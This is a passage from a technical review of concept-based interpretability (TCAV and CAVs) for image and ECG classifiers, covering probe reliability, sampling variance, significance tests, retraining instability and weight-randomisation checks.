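Opposites should have a negative similarity, or at least a lower one than unrelated signs. Repeated CAVs for the same concept reached a similarity of only about 0.4, so a value of 0.13 with the "absent" reference is almost a third of what was achievable. The values for this reference fit the earlier explanation that contrasting with "absent" images brings out what the two forms share.

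With the random reference, the similarity between opposites disappeared, but atypical pigmentation and irregular dots, streaks and pigment networks had similarities of 0.06 to 0.14 with one another. These features tend to occur together in melanomas, so their CAVs may share a component that represents malignancy in general. Because TCAV counts how often the directional derivative is positive and ignores its size, a small shared component could be enough to give all of them high scores for melanoma. This would also explain why such weak probes gave plausible results, although the researchers did not test this.

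Nicolson and colleagues therefore rejected both sets of clinical CAVs, one because its accuracy was low and the other because its CAVs for opposite concepts were similar. The decision is sound for the labels they used, but it does not show that the network ignores these signs. They did not try contrasting irregular forms directly with regular ones.

The CAVs for the misleading features matched their concepts better, but not completely. The spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as expected, but those for dark borders were high only at the top, which suggested a bias in the concept images. Randomly flipping the images improved the accuracy for all three concepts. Even so, rulers appeared to make a melanoma prediction more likely based on one layer and less likely based on another, although the two probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers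 drew no conclusion about rulers and found only weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners.

### Learning from entangled and position-dependent CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues argue that analysts can use these properties to learn about a network and need not give up CAVs because of them. They trained an Elements network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and computed separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. For that class, the CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random CAVs. Comparing the two therefore showed that the network's response depends on where the stripes are. A single CAV for stripes also had a high score, but it could not have revealed the effect of position.

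Overlap between CAVs can also be informative. When each object could have only one colour, the CAV for "red" pointed away from those for "green" and "blue", so the network had in effect learned that one colour rules out the others. In an ImageNet network, the CAVs closest to the one for "field" were those for "grass" and "earth".

This use of CAVs depends on a concept set that the analyst controls. In the test of left and right, the researchers could place the stripes wherever they wanted, so a difference in the scores had to come from the network. In the same ImageNet analysis, where the researchers did not have this control, "sidewalk" was close to "hedge", but many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road, so the similarity may come from the photographs rather than the network. With 70 skin images from another collection, an analyst can rarely tell these two explanations apart.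 In a review of studies that apply CAVs to medical images and common vision collections, Nicolson and colleagues found that almost none had checked for any of the three properties, and the exceptions only compared layers.

### The checks in order

The order of the checks matters because a CAV that fails an early check can still do well on later ones. In the melanoma case, an analyst who started by comparing layers would have found that most scores agreed.

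| Check | What failure means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compare probe accuracy with shuffled labels | The probe has found no usable direction. The network may still encode the concept in another form. | Report no TCAV score, and do not claim that the network ignores the concept. |
| Recompute the CAV with other reference examples | The direction depends on the sample. | Collect more examples or average several CAVs. |
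| Test on images without the usual companion | The CAV stands largely for the companion. | Balance the companion across concept and reference examples. |
| Compare with opposite and related concepts | The CAV contains something the concepts share. | Contrast opposites directly, and add examples that separate related concepts. |
| Map the spatial norms | The CAV prefers a position that the concept does not explain. | Flip the images, or pool if position is irrelevant. |
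| Test several layers, and a class with a known answer | If the known answer is wrong, the layer is unsuitable. If only the layers disagree, the concept may change its role within the network. | Drop unsuitable layers and report the others separately. |

If two CAVs still overlap after the analyst has balanced the concept set, the network itself probably does not separate the concepts. The analyst can then report that the network responds to the pair, but not which concept it relies on.

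## Measuring how much the result depends on the sample

Even when a CAV represents the right concept, different concept examples or reference examples would have given a different vector and perhaps a different TCAV score. Analysts usually respond by repeating the calculation and averaging the scores. Often they change only the reference examples between repetitions, so the repetitions don't measure how much the score depends on the concept examples.

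### The effect of more reference examples

Wenkmann and Garreau studied the common situation in which the analyst has a fixed set of n concept examples but can draw any number N of reference examples. They measure how much a CAV varies by its total variance, the sum of the variances of its entries. For the difference of means, the result takes one line. The average of the concept examples is the same in every run, so all the variation comes from the average of the reference examples:

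total variance = tr(Σ) / N

The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the individual activations across reference examples. Using ten times as many reference examples cuts the total variance to a tenth.

For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau proved a theorem that gives the same rate. As N grows, the CAV approaches a fixed limit, and its remaining deviation from that limit, multiplied by √N, behaves like a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. The theorem has four assumptions:

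1. The reference examples surround the average concept example, so that in every direction a minimum share of them lies beyond it.
2. The classifier's offset adjusts at a steady rate to the growing imbalance between the two groups.
3. The CAV approaches a fixed limit.
4. Very large activations are sufficiently rare.

Because of the third assumption, the theorem describes how fast the CAV converges but does not prove that it converges. The first assumption could fail in medicine if the reference examples are everyday photographs, because they may all lie to one side of the skin lesions.

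It also follows from their equations what the limit is:

limiting CAV = (n/λ) × (average concept example − weighted average of the reference examples)

Here λ is the regularisation strength, and the weights are largest for reference examples that resemble the concept. With very many reference examples, logistic regression therefore also computes a difference between two averages. The concept examples affect the resulting direction mainly through their average.

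Wenkmann and Garreau tested the prediction on images, tables, text and image-text combinations. For each N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 CAVs with newly drawn reference examples and measured their variance. They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the part of the variance that does not shrink as N grows. The table is calculated from these curves. It covers one layer of ResNet50, with concepts such as "striped", and one layer of a BERT language model that judges film reviews, with groups of adjectives as concepts.

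| Estimator | Images: fall in CAV variance from N = 10 to 300 | Images: standard deviation of the score at N = 300 | Text: fall in CAV variance from N = 10 to 300 | Text: standard deviation of the score at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86% | 0.04 | 79% | 0.15 |
| Support vector machine | 37% | 0.06 | 49% | 0.19 |
| Difference of means | 95% | 0.02 | 97% | 0.04 |

A pure 1/N law would give a fall of 97 per cent. The difference of means comes close to this, but the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software, shows a much smaller fall. This may be because its training algorithm is partly random, and adding reference examples does not remove that randomness.

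### Why the score can keep changing

The sensitivity of a single input is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this largely to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses its sign, like images 3 and 5 in the first section's worked example.

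Scoring more inputs does not solve the problem, because all of them are scored with the same CAV. If a tenth of the inputs in a class are borderline and change sign together, the score changes by 0.1 whether the class has 50 images or 5,000.

The sign of an input's sensitivity keeps changing forever only if that sensitivity is exactly zero at the limiting CAV. If it is small but not zero, the sign eventually settles, although this may take far more reference examples than the 300 in these experiments. The table also suggests a second cause. On the text data, the score remained unsteady with the two classifiers, whose CAVs had stopped settling, but not with the difference of means. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, likewise attribute much of the variation in TCAV scores to the type of probe. In tests on five datasets and four kinds of network, the difference of means gave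 steadier scores than a support vector machine.

Wenkmann and Garreau advise anyone who needs the CAV itself, for instance to remove a bias from a network, to use the difference of means and put all the reference examples into one run. For a TCAV score, they recommend dividing the examples among several runs and averaging the scores. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average over s runs is the variance of a single score divided by s. In a test with 2,000 reference images, dividing the images among more runs made the average steadier. Doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long.

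### Replacing the count with a smooth score

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues give the opposite advice, which is to compute one CAV from all the data and change the score instead. The smooth function that takes the place of the count is:

smooth score = Φ(α × S)

S is the sensitivity, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Strongly positive sensitivities give a value near 1, and strongly negative ones give a value near 0. The parameter α sets how steep the transition is, and a very large α gives the same result as the ordinary count.

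To compare the methods, they assume that the sensitivity of one input varies normally around its true value μ with variance σ²/N. Unlike in Wenkmann and Garreau's setting, N here counts all the images behind the CAV, including the concept examples. The ratio r = √N·μ/σ is the true sensitivity divided by its standard error. With s runs that share the N images between them, the formulas are:

ordinary score: mean Φ(r), variance Φ(r) × (1 − Φ(r))

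average of s runs: mean Φ(r/√s), variance Φ(r/√s) × (1 − Φ(r/√s)) / s

For a weak positive effect with r = 0.4, the ordinary score has mean Φ(0.4) = 0.66 and variance 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.23. With five runs, r/√5 is 0.18, so the mean is Φ(0.18) = 0.57 and the variance is 0.57 × 0.43 / 5 = 0.05. The table also gives the smooth score for two values of α.

| Score for one input, r = 0.4 | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error |
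|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, one CAV | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Average of five runs | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Smooth score, α matched to five runs | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Smooth score, α = √N/σ | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The last column gives the error relative to the correct answer, which is 1 because the effect is positive. Always answering 0.5, which requires no analysis, would give an error of 0.25. With evidence this weak, the ordinary score is worse than that, and the other scores are only slightly better. Averaging five runs greatly lowers the variance, but it also moves the mean towards 0.5 because each run has only a fifth of the images.

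Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of α. The first reproduces the mean of the five-run average and has about a third less variance in this example. With the second, α = √N/σ, the smooth score equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, provided the analyst has no prior opinion about the effect.

For a whole class, each input needs its own standard error τ, because the same uncertainty in the CAV affects inputs with different gradients differently. For the difference of means, it follows from their formulas that the analyst can project all the activations onto the input's gradient and calculate two ordinary variances:

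τ² = (variance of the projected concept examples)/n + (variance of the projected reference examples)/N

In this formula, N is again the number of reference examples only. The class score is the average of Φ(S/τ) over all inputs. In the worked example of the first section, the five sensitivities were 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.8 and 0.1, and the TCAV score was 0.8. If every τ were 0.2, the smooth scores would be 1.00, 1.00, 0.84, 0.00 and 0.69, with an average of 0.71. With the slightly different CAV, which lowered the TCAV score to 0.4, the average would be 0.49. The two CAVs' smooth scores would therefore differ by about 0.2, while their TCAV scores differ by 0.4.

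Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, with ten attributes, ten species and three networks. They computed each CAV 250 times from 40, 160 or 400 images. The ordinary score varied most in every setting. The smooth score matched to five runs varied least and stayed close to the five-run average. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it helps little when analysts only want to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

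They also compared the scores with two versions of the correct answer. One used a CAV from all the available images. The other compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, so that the CAV could not pick up the species instead. The two versions often differed considerably. The error of some smooth scores, measured against the species-balanced version, rose slightly as the number of images grew. The researchers attribute this to the random error shrinking, which left the systematic difference between the two directions more visible. Smoothing accounts for the uncertainty of an estimated CAV but cannot correct a CAV that represents something other than the intended attribute.

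### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers find that the CAV settles at a rate of 1/N and that counting signs makes the score unstable. To reduce this instability, Wenkmann and Garreau average the score over five runs, while Schnoor and colleagues use a formula to compute a matched smooth score. Schnoor and colleagues proved that, under their model, this smooth score is the expected result of the five-run average once the CAV from all the data is known.

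Schnoor and colleagues treat the shift towards 0.5 as bias, but Wenkmann and Garreau judge the scores by their variance alone, so by their measure the shift does not count against splitting the data.

The papers also differ in which examples they split between runs. In *α-TCAV*, each of the five runs uses a fifth of the concept examples and a fifth of the reference examples, so an analyst with 20 concept examples would have four per run. Wenkmann and Garreau use all the concept examples in every run. If new reference examples are freely available, they don't need to be split either. Five full-size runs would keep the mean at 0.66 in the example and lower the variance to about 0.05, provided that only the reference examples vary.

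For small concept sets, the formula for τ is a better reason to prefer the smooth score than Wenkmann and Garreau's runs are, because the formula includes the uncertainty from the concept examples, which the runs leave out by design.

### What more reference examples cannot repair

If the concept examples are also a random sample, the total variance of a difference of means has two parts:

total variance = tr(Σ₊)/n + tr(Σ₋)/N

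Σ₊ describes the variation among concept examples and Σ₋ the variation among reference examples. The table sets both traces to 1.

| Concept examples (n) | Reference examples (N) | Total variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.0600 | – |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.0501 | −17% |
| 25 | 100 | 0.0500 | −17% |
| 40 | 100 | 0.0350 | −42% |

Adding five concept examples reduces the uncertainty as much as adding 9,900 reference examples. An analyst who repeats the calculation with new reference examples but the same concept examples would not notice this. With the 9,900 extra reference examples, the variance between runs would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, which looks like a 99 per cent improvement, but the real uncertainty would fall by only 17 per cent.

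In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples without changing the procedure for the reference examples. More concept examples made the CAV and the sensitivities steadier in all four kinds of data, though the TCAV score again improved less regularly. They warn that a larger concept set can still represent the concept badly.

The same problem affects the similarity of about 0.4 between repeated CAVs in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network. Those CAVs used the same 70 concept images and differed only in their reference examples, so any accidental feature of the concept images appears in every CAV and counts as agreement. CAVs built from different patients' images would probably have been even less alike.

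### Resampling by patient

New patients would be the best test, but an analyst who has none can approximate it with the bootstrap, which treats the existing sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. List the patients who contributed to the concept set.
2. Draw the same number of patients from the list at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Take all the images of each drawn patient, with their labels, and compute a new CAV and a new score.
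4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and sort the scores. The range from the 25th to the 975th is an approximate 95 per cent interval.

An interval that includes 0.5 does not support a claim that the concept makes the network more or less likely to predict the class. The difference of means is fast enough to make 1,000 repetitions practical. If the claim is about melanomas in general, not just those in the sample, the analyst should also resample the patients whose images are used to compute the score.

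Drawing images instead of patients would make the interval too narrow, since photographs of the same patient resemble one another. With m images per patient and a correlation c between them, the variance of an average is larger by the factor:

1 + (m − 1) × c

Suppose 20 concept examples come from five patients with four images each, and the correlation between images from the same patient is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the 20 images contain about as much information as 20 / 2.8 ≈ 7 images from different patients.

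The bootstrap cannot make up for having very few patients. With five patients, there are only 126 different resamples, and the bootstrap underestimates the variance of an average by a fifth. Leaving out each patient in turn and reporting every score is then more informative, because a reader can see whether the result depends on one patient. Neither procedure detects errors that affect every patient's data, such as those caused by a single labeller's habits.

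### The usual significance test

Most TCAV studies report a significance test instead of an interval. Kim and colleagues proposed training the probe many times, typically 500, with new random examples each time, and using a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues describe a common variant with 30 runs. It compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on two random sets of images and requires a p-value below 0.01.

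A t-test divides the observed difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation between the runs divided by √s, where s is the number of runs. The test is valid only if each run provides independent evidence about the concept. Runs that share concept examples don't provide independent evidence, and the analyst can make the standard error as small as desired by adding more of them.

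Suppose a concept has no effect, so the score would average 0.5 over all possible concept sets. One particular set of concept examples shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each draw of reference examples adds another random amount of the same size. With 30 runs:

standard error in the test = 0.1/√30 = 0.018

actual standard deviation of the average = √(0.1² + 0.1²/30) = 0.102

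The test would find a significant effect at the 5 per cent level about 70 per cent of the time, or about 93 per cent with 500 runs. It does answer the narrower question of whether the score would stay on the same side of 0.5 if the analyst kept these concept examples and changed only the reference examples.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* reports false alarms on this scale in a real network. It tested GoogLeNet with pairs that seem unrelated, such as textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron". The t-test found a significant effect in every case. The study recommends a permutation test instead:

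1. Shuffle the labels "concept" and "reference" among the images of the concept set.
2. Train a new CAV on the shuffled labels and calculate its score.
3. Repeat this, for example 500 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

This test compares the real score with the full spread of scores from meaningless CAVs, so running it longer does not make a result more significant. If patients contributed several images each, the analyst should keep each patient's images together when shuffling. The table shows the share of false alarms for the shark class before correction for multiple tests. The study computes its own score by moving the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and recording how the class probability changes.

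| Test | TCAV score | The study's own score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

With a better test alone, 60 per cent of the results for the ordinary TCAV score remained significant. Using the study's own score and correcting for multiple tests removed all the false alarms. The network may use some of these concepts, though, so some of the supposed false alarms may be real effects.

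The permutation test fails in the other direction in a layer directly before a linear output, where a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. Every shuffled CAV is exactly as far from 0.5 as the real one, so the p-value is always 1. Using the average sensitivity instead, with all CAVs scaled to the same length, avoids this problem. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are common in practice. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, found that 95.8 per cent of the scores from Captum, a widely used software library, were this extreme.

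Rahman and colleagues also ran their own version of TCAV, in which each of 20 runs redrew both the concept examples and the reference examples. This is better than redrawing only the reference examples, but runs that draw from the same pool still share some images. They applied the method to 16 classifiers, each trained to detect one known dermoscopic sign. TCAV passed for a classifier if that sign had the highest average score and differed significantly from random CAVs in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16.

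Significance tests also don't measure alignment. The CAV for "red" that overlapped with "triangle" would easily pass a permutation test, because it differs from a random direction and the network responds to it.

### Many concepts, classes and layers

An analyst who tests 12 signs for 8 diagnoses in 4 layers runs 384 tests. If no effect exists and every test is valid, a 5 per cent significance level produces about 384 × 0.05 = 19 false alarms. A report that shows only the significant results could then consist entirely of false alarms.

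The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/384 = 0.00013. Kim and colleagues used it with a divisor of 2, which would still leave about 10 false alarms across the 384 tests. Dividing by 384 makes false alarms rare but misses many weak effects. It also requires more computing, since 500 shuffles cannot establish a p-value below about 1/500, and reaching 0.00013 takes nearly 7,700.

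The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Rahman and colleagues applied across seven concepts, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The analyst sorts the m p-values, compares the i-th smallest with a limit of 0.05 × i/m, and accepts every concept up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Suppose the seven p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. The first four limits are 0.007, 0.014, 0.021 and 0.029, so the analyst accepts three concepts. The analyst would report four without a correction and only one with Bonferroni.

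Correcting for multiple testing does not fix p-values that are wrong to begin with. In the example with 500 runs and shared concept examples, about 86 per cent of the concepts with no effect would still count as significant at a level of 0.00013. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, the t-test still gave 100 per cent false alarms after a Bonferroni correction. Analysts should therefore fix the test first, then choose in advance the few combinations of concept, class and layer to study, and report how many others they tried.

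### Carrying the uncertainty into the explanation

Intervals and tests are calculated after the explanation has been produced. U-ACE, the method introduced in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023), builds the uncertainty into the explanation itself, so that concepts the network encodes poorly receive less importance. It takes concepts described in words and uses CLIP to rate how well each image matches each description, so it needs no labelled concept examples.

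For each concept, U-ACE looks for the direction in the network's activations that best reproduces CLIP's ratings across a collection of images. The angle α between the two lists of ratings measures how badly the best direction fits (this α has nothing to do with the one in α-TCAV). If θ is the angle between an image and the description in CLIP's space, the estimated strength of the concept in the image and its margin of error are:

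strength = cos θ × cos α

margin of error = sin θ × sin α

Suppose cos θ is 0.8. If the network encodes the concept well, with cos α = 0.95, the strength is 0.76 ± 0.19. If it encodes the concept badly, with cos α = 0.3, the strength is 0.24 ± 0.57.

U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the class output from the concept strengths and penalises large weights on concepts with large margins. In a simplified case, the importance of a concept is:

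importance = (u · w) / (u · u + λσ²)

The vector w describes what the network uses, u is the average direction of the concept, σ² is the uncertainty of that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With u · w = 0.5, u · u = 1 and λ = 1, a concept's importance is 0.5 if σ² = 0 and 0.1 if σ² = 4. An ordinary linear model ignores σ². Piratla and colleagues proved for a simple case that such a model becomes more likely to rank an irrelevant concept first as the list of concepts grows.

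The first test of U-ACE used photographs of cars and planes with the letter U or Z pasted into a corner, and three networks trained with different links between letter and class. U-ACE and the other methods all recovered these differences. When up to 50 irrelevant animal concepts were added, U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts high, while two competing methods that also use CLIP became steadily worse.

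Piratla and colleagues next repeated the comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had explained one scene classifier with two image collections. Piratla's group ranked the concepts, converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured their average difference from the ranks given by a model fitted to human concept labels.

| | TCAV | Competing methods with CLIP | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from human labels, ADE20k | 0.13 | 0.16 and 0.19 | 0.09 |
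| Difference from human labels, Pascal | 0.41 | 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Difference between the two collections | 0.41 | 0.32 and 0.33 | 0.19 |

The last row needs caution, because the explanation based on human labels also changed by 0.41 between the collections. Part of U-ACE's stability comes from pushing the importance of rare or missing concepts towards zero, and a method that gave every concept the same importance would be perfectly stable. The smaller differences from the human labels are better evidence that U-ACE improves the explanations.

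In the last test, Piratla and colleagues looked for known misleading cues in a classifier of everyday objects, such as doors for the class "doormat". U-ACE ranked the known cue among its top 50 concepts, out of a list of 2,020 words, for 36 of 40 classes, compared with 31 and 29 for the competing methods. They measured only how many known cues the method found, and gave only a few examples to show how many of the other top concepts were wrong.

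With little data, U-ACE's margin of error can be misleadingly small. U-ACE calculates the angle α on the same images it uses to fit the direction. If there are fewer images than activations, some direction will usually reproduce CLIP's ratings perfectly, for the same reason that a probe can separate any small training set. α is then zero, and so is the reported uncertainty. The images need no concept labels, so the analyst can often avoid this problem by using several thousand of them or by measuring the fit on held-out images. Piratla and colleagues point out that the margin also excludes uncertainty about whether CLIP can recognize a concept. This is harder to fix in medicine. If CLIP cannot recognize an atypical pigment network, U-ACE may give a small margin of error for the wrong concept.

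## Testing the explanation against retrained networks and altered inputs

Resampling the concept set shows how much an explanation depends on the images the analyst collected, but every resample uses the same network, which was itself trained on a sample. If that sample was small or badly labelled, a second network trained on it might rely on different features. The explanations of the two networks would then differ even if both were correct.

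### Why equally accurate networks can differ

Suppose a hospital trains a network on 40 skin lesions, and two rules could separate the melanomas from the benign lesions. A rule based on irregular streaks is always right, while a rule based on a dark border is wrong about two of the 40. Only those two lesions can distinguish the rules during training. If each label has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, both of those labels are correct only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. Otherwise the border rule fits the labels at least as well as the streak rule. With 400 lesions, 20 would distinguish the rules, and the border rule would fit at least as well only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

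As with concept labels, more data help only against random errors, not against a labeller who tends to call lesions with dark borders malignant.

Real networks can combine many such features. Where the data do not settle the combination, the random starting weights and the order of the training images do. Researchers call the models that perform about equally well on a task its Rashomon set. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, define it with a tolerance ε:

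Rashomon set = all models with validation loss < (validation loss of a reference model) + ε

In one study of many models trained to predict a car's actions from traffic scenes, the models within the tolerance differed considerably in which features mattered. Noise makes the problem worse because it makes competing models harder to tell apart by their performance, as *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) explains.

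### What changes when the network is retrained

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten concept bottleneck models on each of several image collections, changing only the random seed. They kept the models whose task and concept accuracy were both within roughly 1.5 percentage points of the best model's, and listed the ten most important concepts for each. The combined list had 36 different concepts for skin lesions and 51 for birds, whereas complete agreement would have produced ten.

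These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a concept that slips from tenth to eleventh place drops off a model's list. For two similar bird species, the concept predictions of different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. Retraining with new seeds alone may not reveal the full range of possible explanations. When Feng and colleagues trained models with a penalty for resembling one another, the combined lists grew to 57 and 63 concepts, while accuracy stayed similar.

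Whether a network encodes a concept seems to depend less on the training run. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for "snake" and for a visual pattern in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area. They removed up to 10,000 of the training images that had contributed most to each concept and retrained the networks, but probe accuracy did not change. The test for the visual pattern used only 20 images, so it could have missed a moderate change. The study also did not measure whether the networks used either concept, and two networks that encode streaks equally well can still give them different weight in a diagnosis.

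A direct way to test the effect of weak training data is to train networks on ever smaller or more badly labelled datasets and compare their concept explanations. Such studies appear to be very rare. In the caption experiment described at the start, Kim and colleagues varied the noise in the training data, and for cucumbers the score of the image concept rose with the noise, as it should have. But the noise was in the captions, not the class labels, and they trained only one network per noise level, so chance differences between training runs could have contributed. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) studied wrong class labels, but with heat maps rather than concept explanations. After researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a collection of birds and dogs, the heat maps for the mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels,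 so a reader could not have spotted the errors from them.

### Five networks for atrial fibrillation

*Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most direct evidence on TCAV and retraining. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to detect atrial fibrillation, a disorder that makes the heartbeat irregular. They used 84 recordings of about a day each, cut into ten-second windows. On new patients, the network ranked a window with fibrillation above one without it 97.6 per cent of the time.

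They tested three concepts at three depths in the network: irregular timing between beats, ectopic (abnormal) beats, and closeness to a change of rhythm. For each concept at each depth, they computed 200 CAVs, each from up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without, and compared their TCAV scores with those of CAVs trained on randomly labelled windows.

All three concepts are more common during fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing might instead represent fibrillation itself. To control for this, the researchers rebuilt every CAV using only windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same. Of the other three, one changed direction, one lost significance and one became significant. The control may also have changed the concept. Without fibrillation, irregular timing often comes from ectopic beats, and a good detector might well treat that kind of irregularity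 as evidence against fibrillation.

They then trained four more copies of the network with different seeds, keeping the data split and settings fixed, and repeated the controlled analysis. In the table, a plus sign means the concept raises the output for fibrillation, a minus sign means the concept lowers it, and brackets mark results that were not significant.

| Concept | Layer | Original network | Retrained networks |
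|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | +, +, +, + |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | −, +, +, (+) |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | (−), +, (−), + |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | +, +, +, + |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | −, +, +, + |
| Ectopic beats | Final | + | (−), +, +, + |
| Closeness to rhythm change | Early | + | −, −, −, + |
| Closeness to rhythm change | Middle | (−) | −, −, −, − |
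| Closeness to rhythm change | Final | − | (+), −, +, + |

Jennah and colleagues count three results as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. However, their rule for replication requires a significant result in all five networks, and only two results meet it. The third, for closeness to a rhythm change in the middle layer, was not significant in the original network. The four reversed results were all significant in the original network and had passed the fibrillation control without changing direction, so neither check had revealed a problem.

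The five networks may work in the same way despite the reversals. As the previous section explained, a significance test over many CAVs from the same pool of examples can flag very small effects, so some reversals may be between two weak effects. The CAVs may also be inaccurate. Irregular timing is a defining sign of fibrillation, yet it appeared to count against the diagnosis in the middle layer of an accurate network. The study computed its CAVs by logistic regression, and shared noise can tilt a CAV computed this way far enough to reverse the sign of an effect. Repeating the analysis with the difference of means would help show whether the reversals come from the networks or from the CAVs.

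The researchers present their result as proof that such instability can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. They tested one architecture on one dataset, and their control did not cover differences between patients or recording conditions. They also do not report the accuracy of the four retrained copies, so it is unclear whether all five networks performed equally well.

Agreement among five networks is also weak evidence for a result. If the direction were a coin toss in each network, all five would agree one time in 16. Even when all five agree, up to 45 per cent of retrained networks could show the opposite direction, because five networks drawn from such a population would all show the observed direction about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If 20 networks agree, this limit falls to 14 per cent.

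Whether an analyst needs to retrain the network depends on the claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the group of models that perform about equally well on the same task. That is enough for a hospital that wants to know how its installed network works, though it needs a new explanation whenever the supplier retrains the network. A researcher who claims that fibrillation detectors rely on ectopic beats needs to test several networks. Analysts should also specify what they repeated. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), an audit of concept explanations for medical images, measures "consistency" by analysing the same image repeatedly, which does not show whether the explanation would change after retraining.

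### Randomising the weights

Another check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. It became common after researchers found that some heat-map methods produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks, a finding described in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025). *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) follows the usual procedure, which randomises one layer after another, starting with the one nearest the output, and compares each new map with the original. An explanation that stays the same after the learned weights are gone cannot be describing what the network learned, so it must come from the images or the network's architecture.

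With TCAV, it helps to randomise the layers up to the chosen one and the layers after it separately. Randomising only the later layers leaves the CAV unchanged but alters the gradients, so the TCAV score should change. One random version is not enough, because if those layers are linear, any single CAV scores 0 or 1, and random weights will reproduce a score of 1 about half the time. The analyst should therefore compare the original score with the scores from many random versions.

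Randomising the layers before the chosen one tests the probe. The probe will normally still have some success, because random layers pass on information about the input. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful features in language models scored 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 on trained ones, where chance is 0.5. A probe for redness may do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, in which case its accuracy would not show that training had taught the network about redness. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used a related control, training probes on the raw input to find out how much of a concept they could recover without the network.

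Some measures fail the check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that trained and randomised language models received similar automatic ratings for how understandable their features are. Other methods pass, such as CRAFT, which discovers concepts without labels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applied it to a randomised ResNet50, and the concepts for "chain saw" became mostly colours. But passing is only a minimum requirement. The misleading score for "red" that came from triangles would probably pass too, since the network had to learn to recognise triangles.

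A variant of the check keeps the training process but shuffles the class labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks can fit completely random labels with little change in how training proceeds. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reported that such networks still learn structure in the images. A probe may therefore find clinical signs in a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, so high probe accuracy does not show that the training labels are reliable.

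### Networks whose rule is known

An explanation is easiest to check when researchers have fixed what the network must rely on, as in the Elements images. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, used an even simpler case, training a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in noisy pictures. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. TCAV still marked colour as significant in two of the three layers.

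The scores for irrelevant concepts were usually close to 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. The network did respond very slightly to colour, and counting signs made this response look as important as a strong one. Schrouff and colleagues propose measuring the effect of a larger change. In one version, the analyst subtracts a multiple λ of the CAV v from the activations a and records how much the predicted probability falls:

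effect = hₖ(a) − hₖ(a − λv)

Here hₖ is the probability of class k. A concept whose removal lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.90 gets an effect of 0.02, and one whose removal lowers it from 0.90 to 0.10 gets an effect of 0.80. In the bar pictures, the new measure gave colour an effect close to zero.

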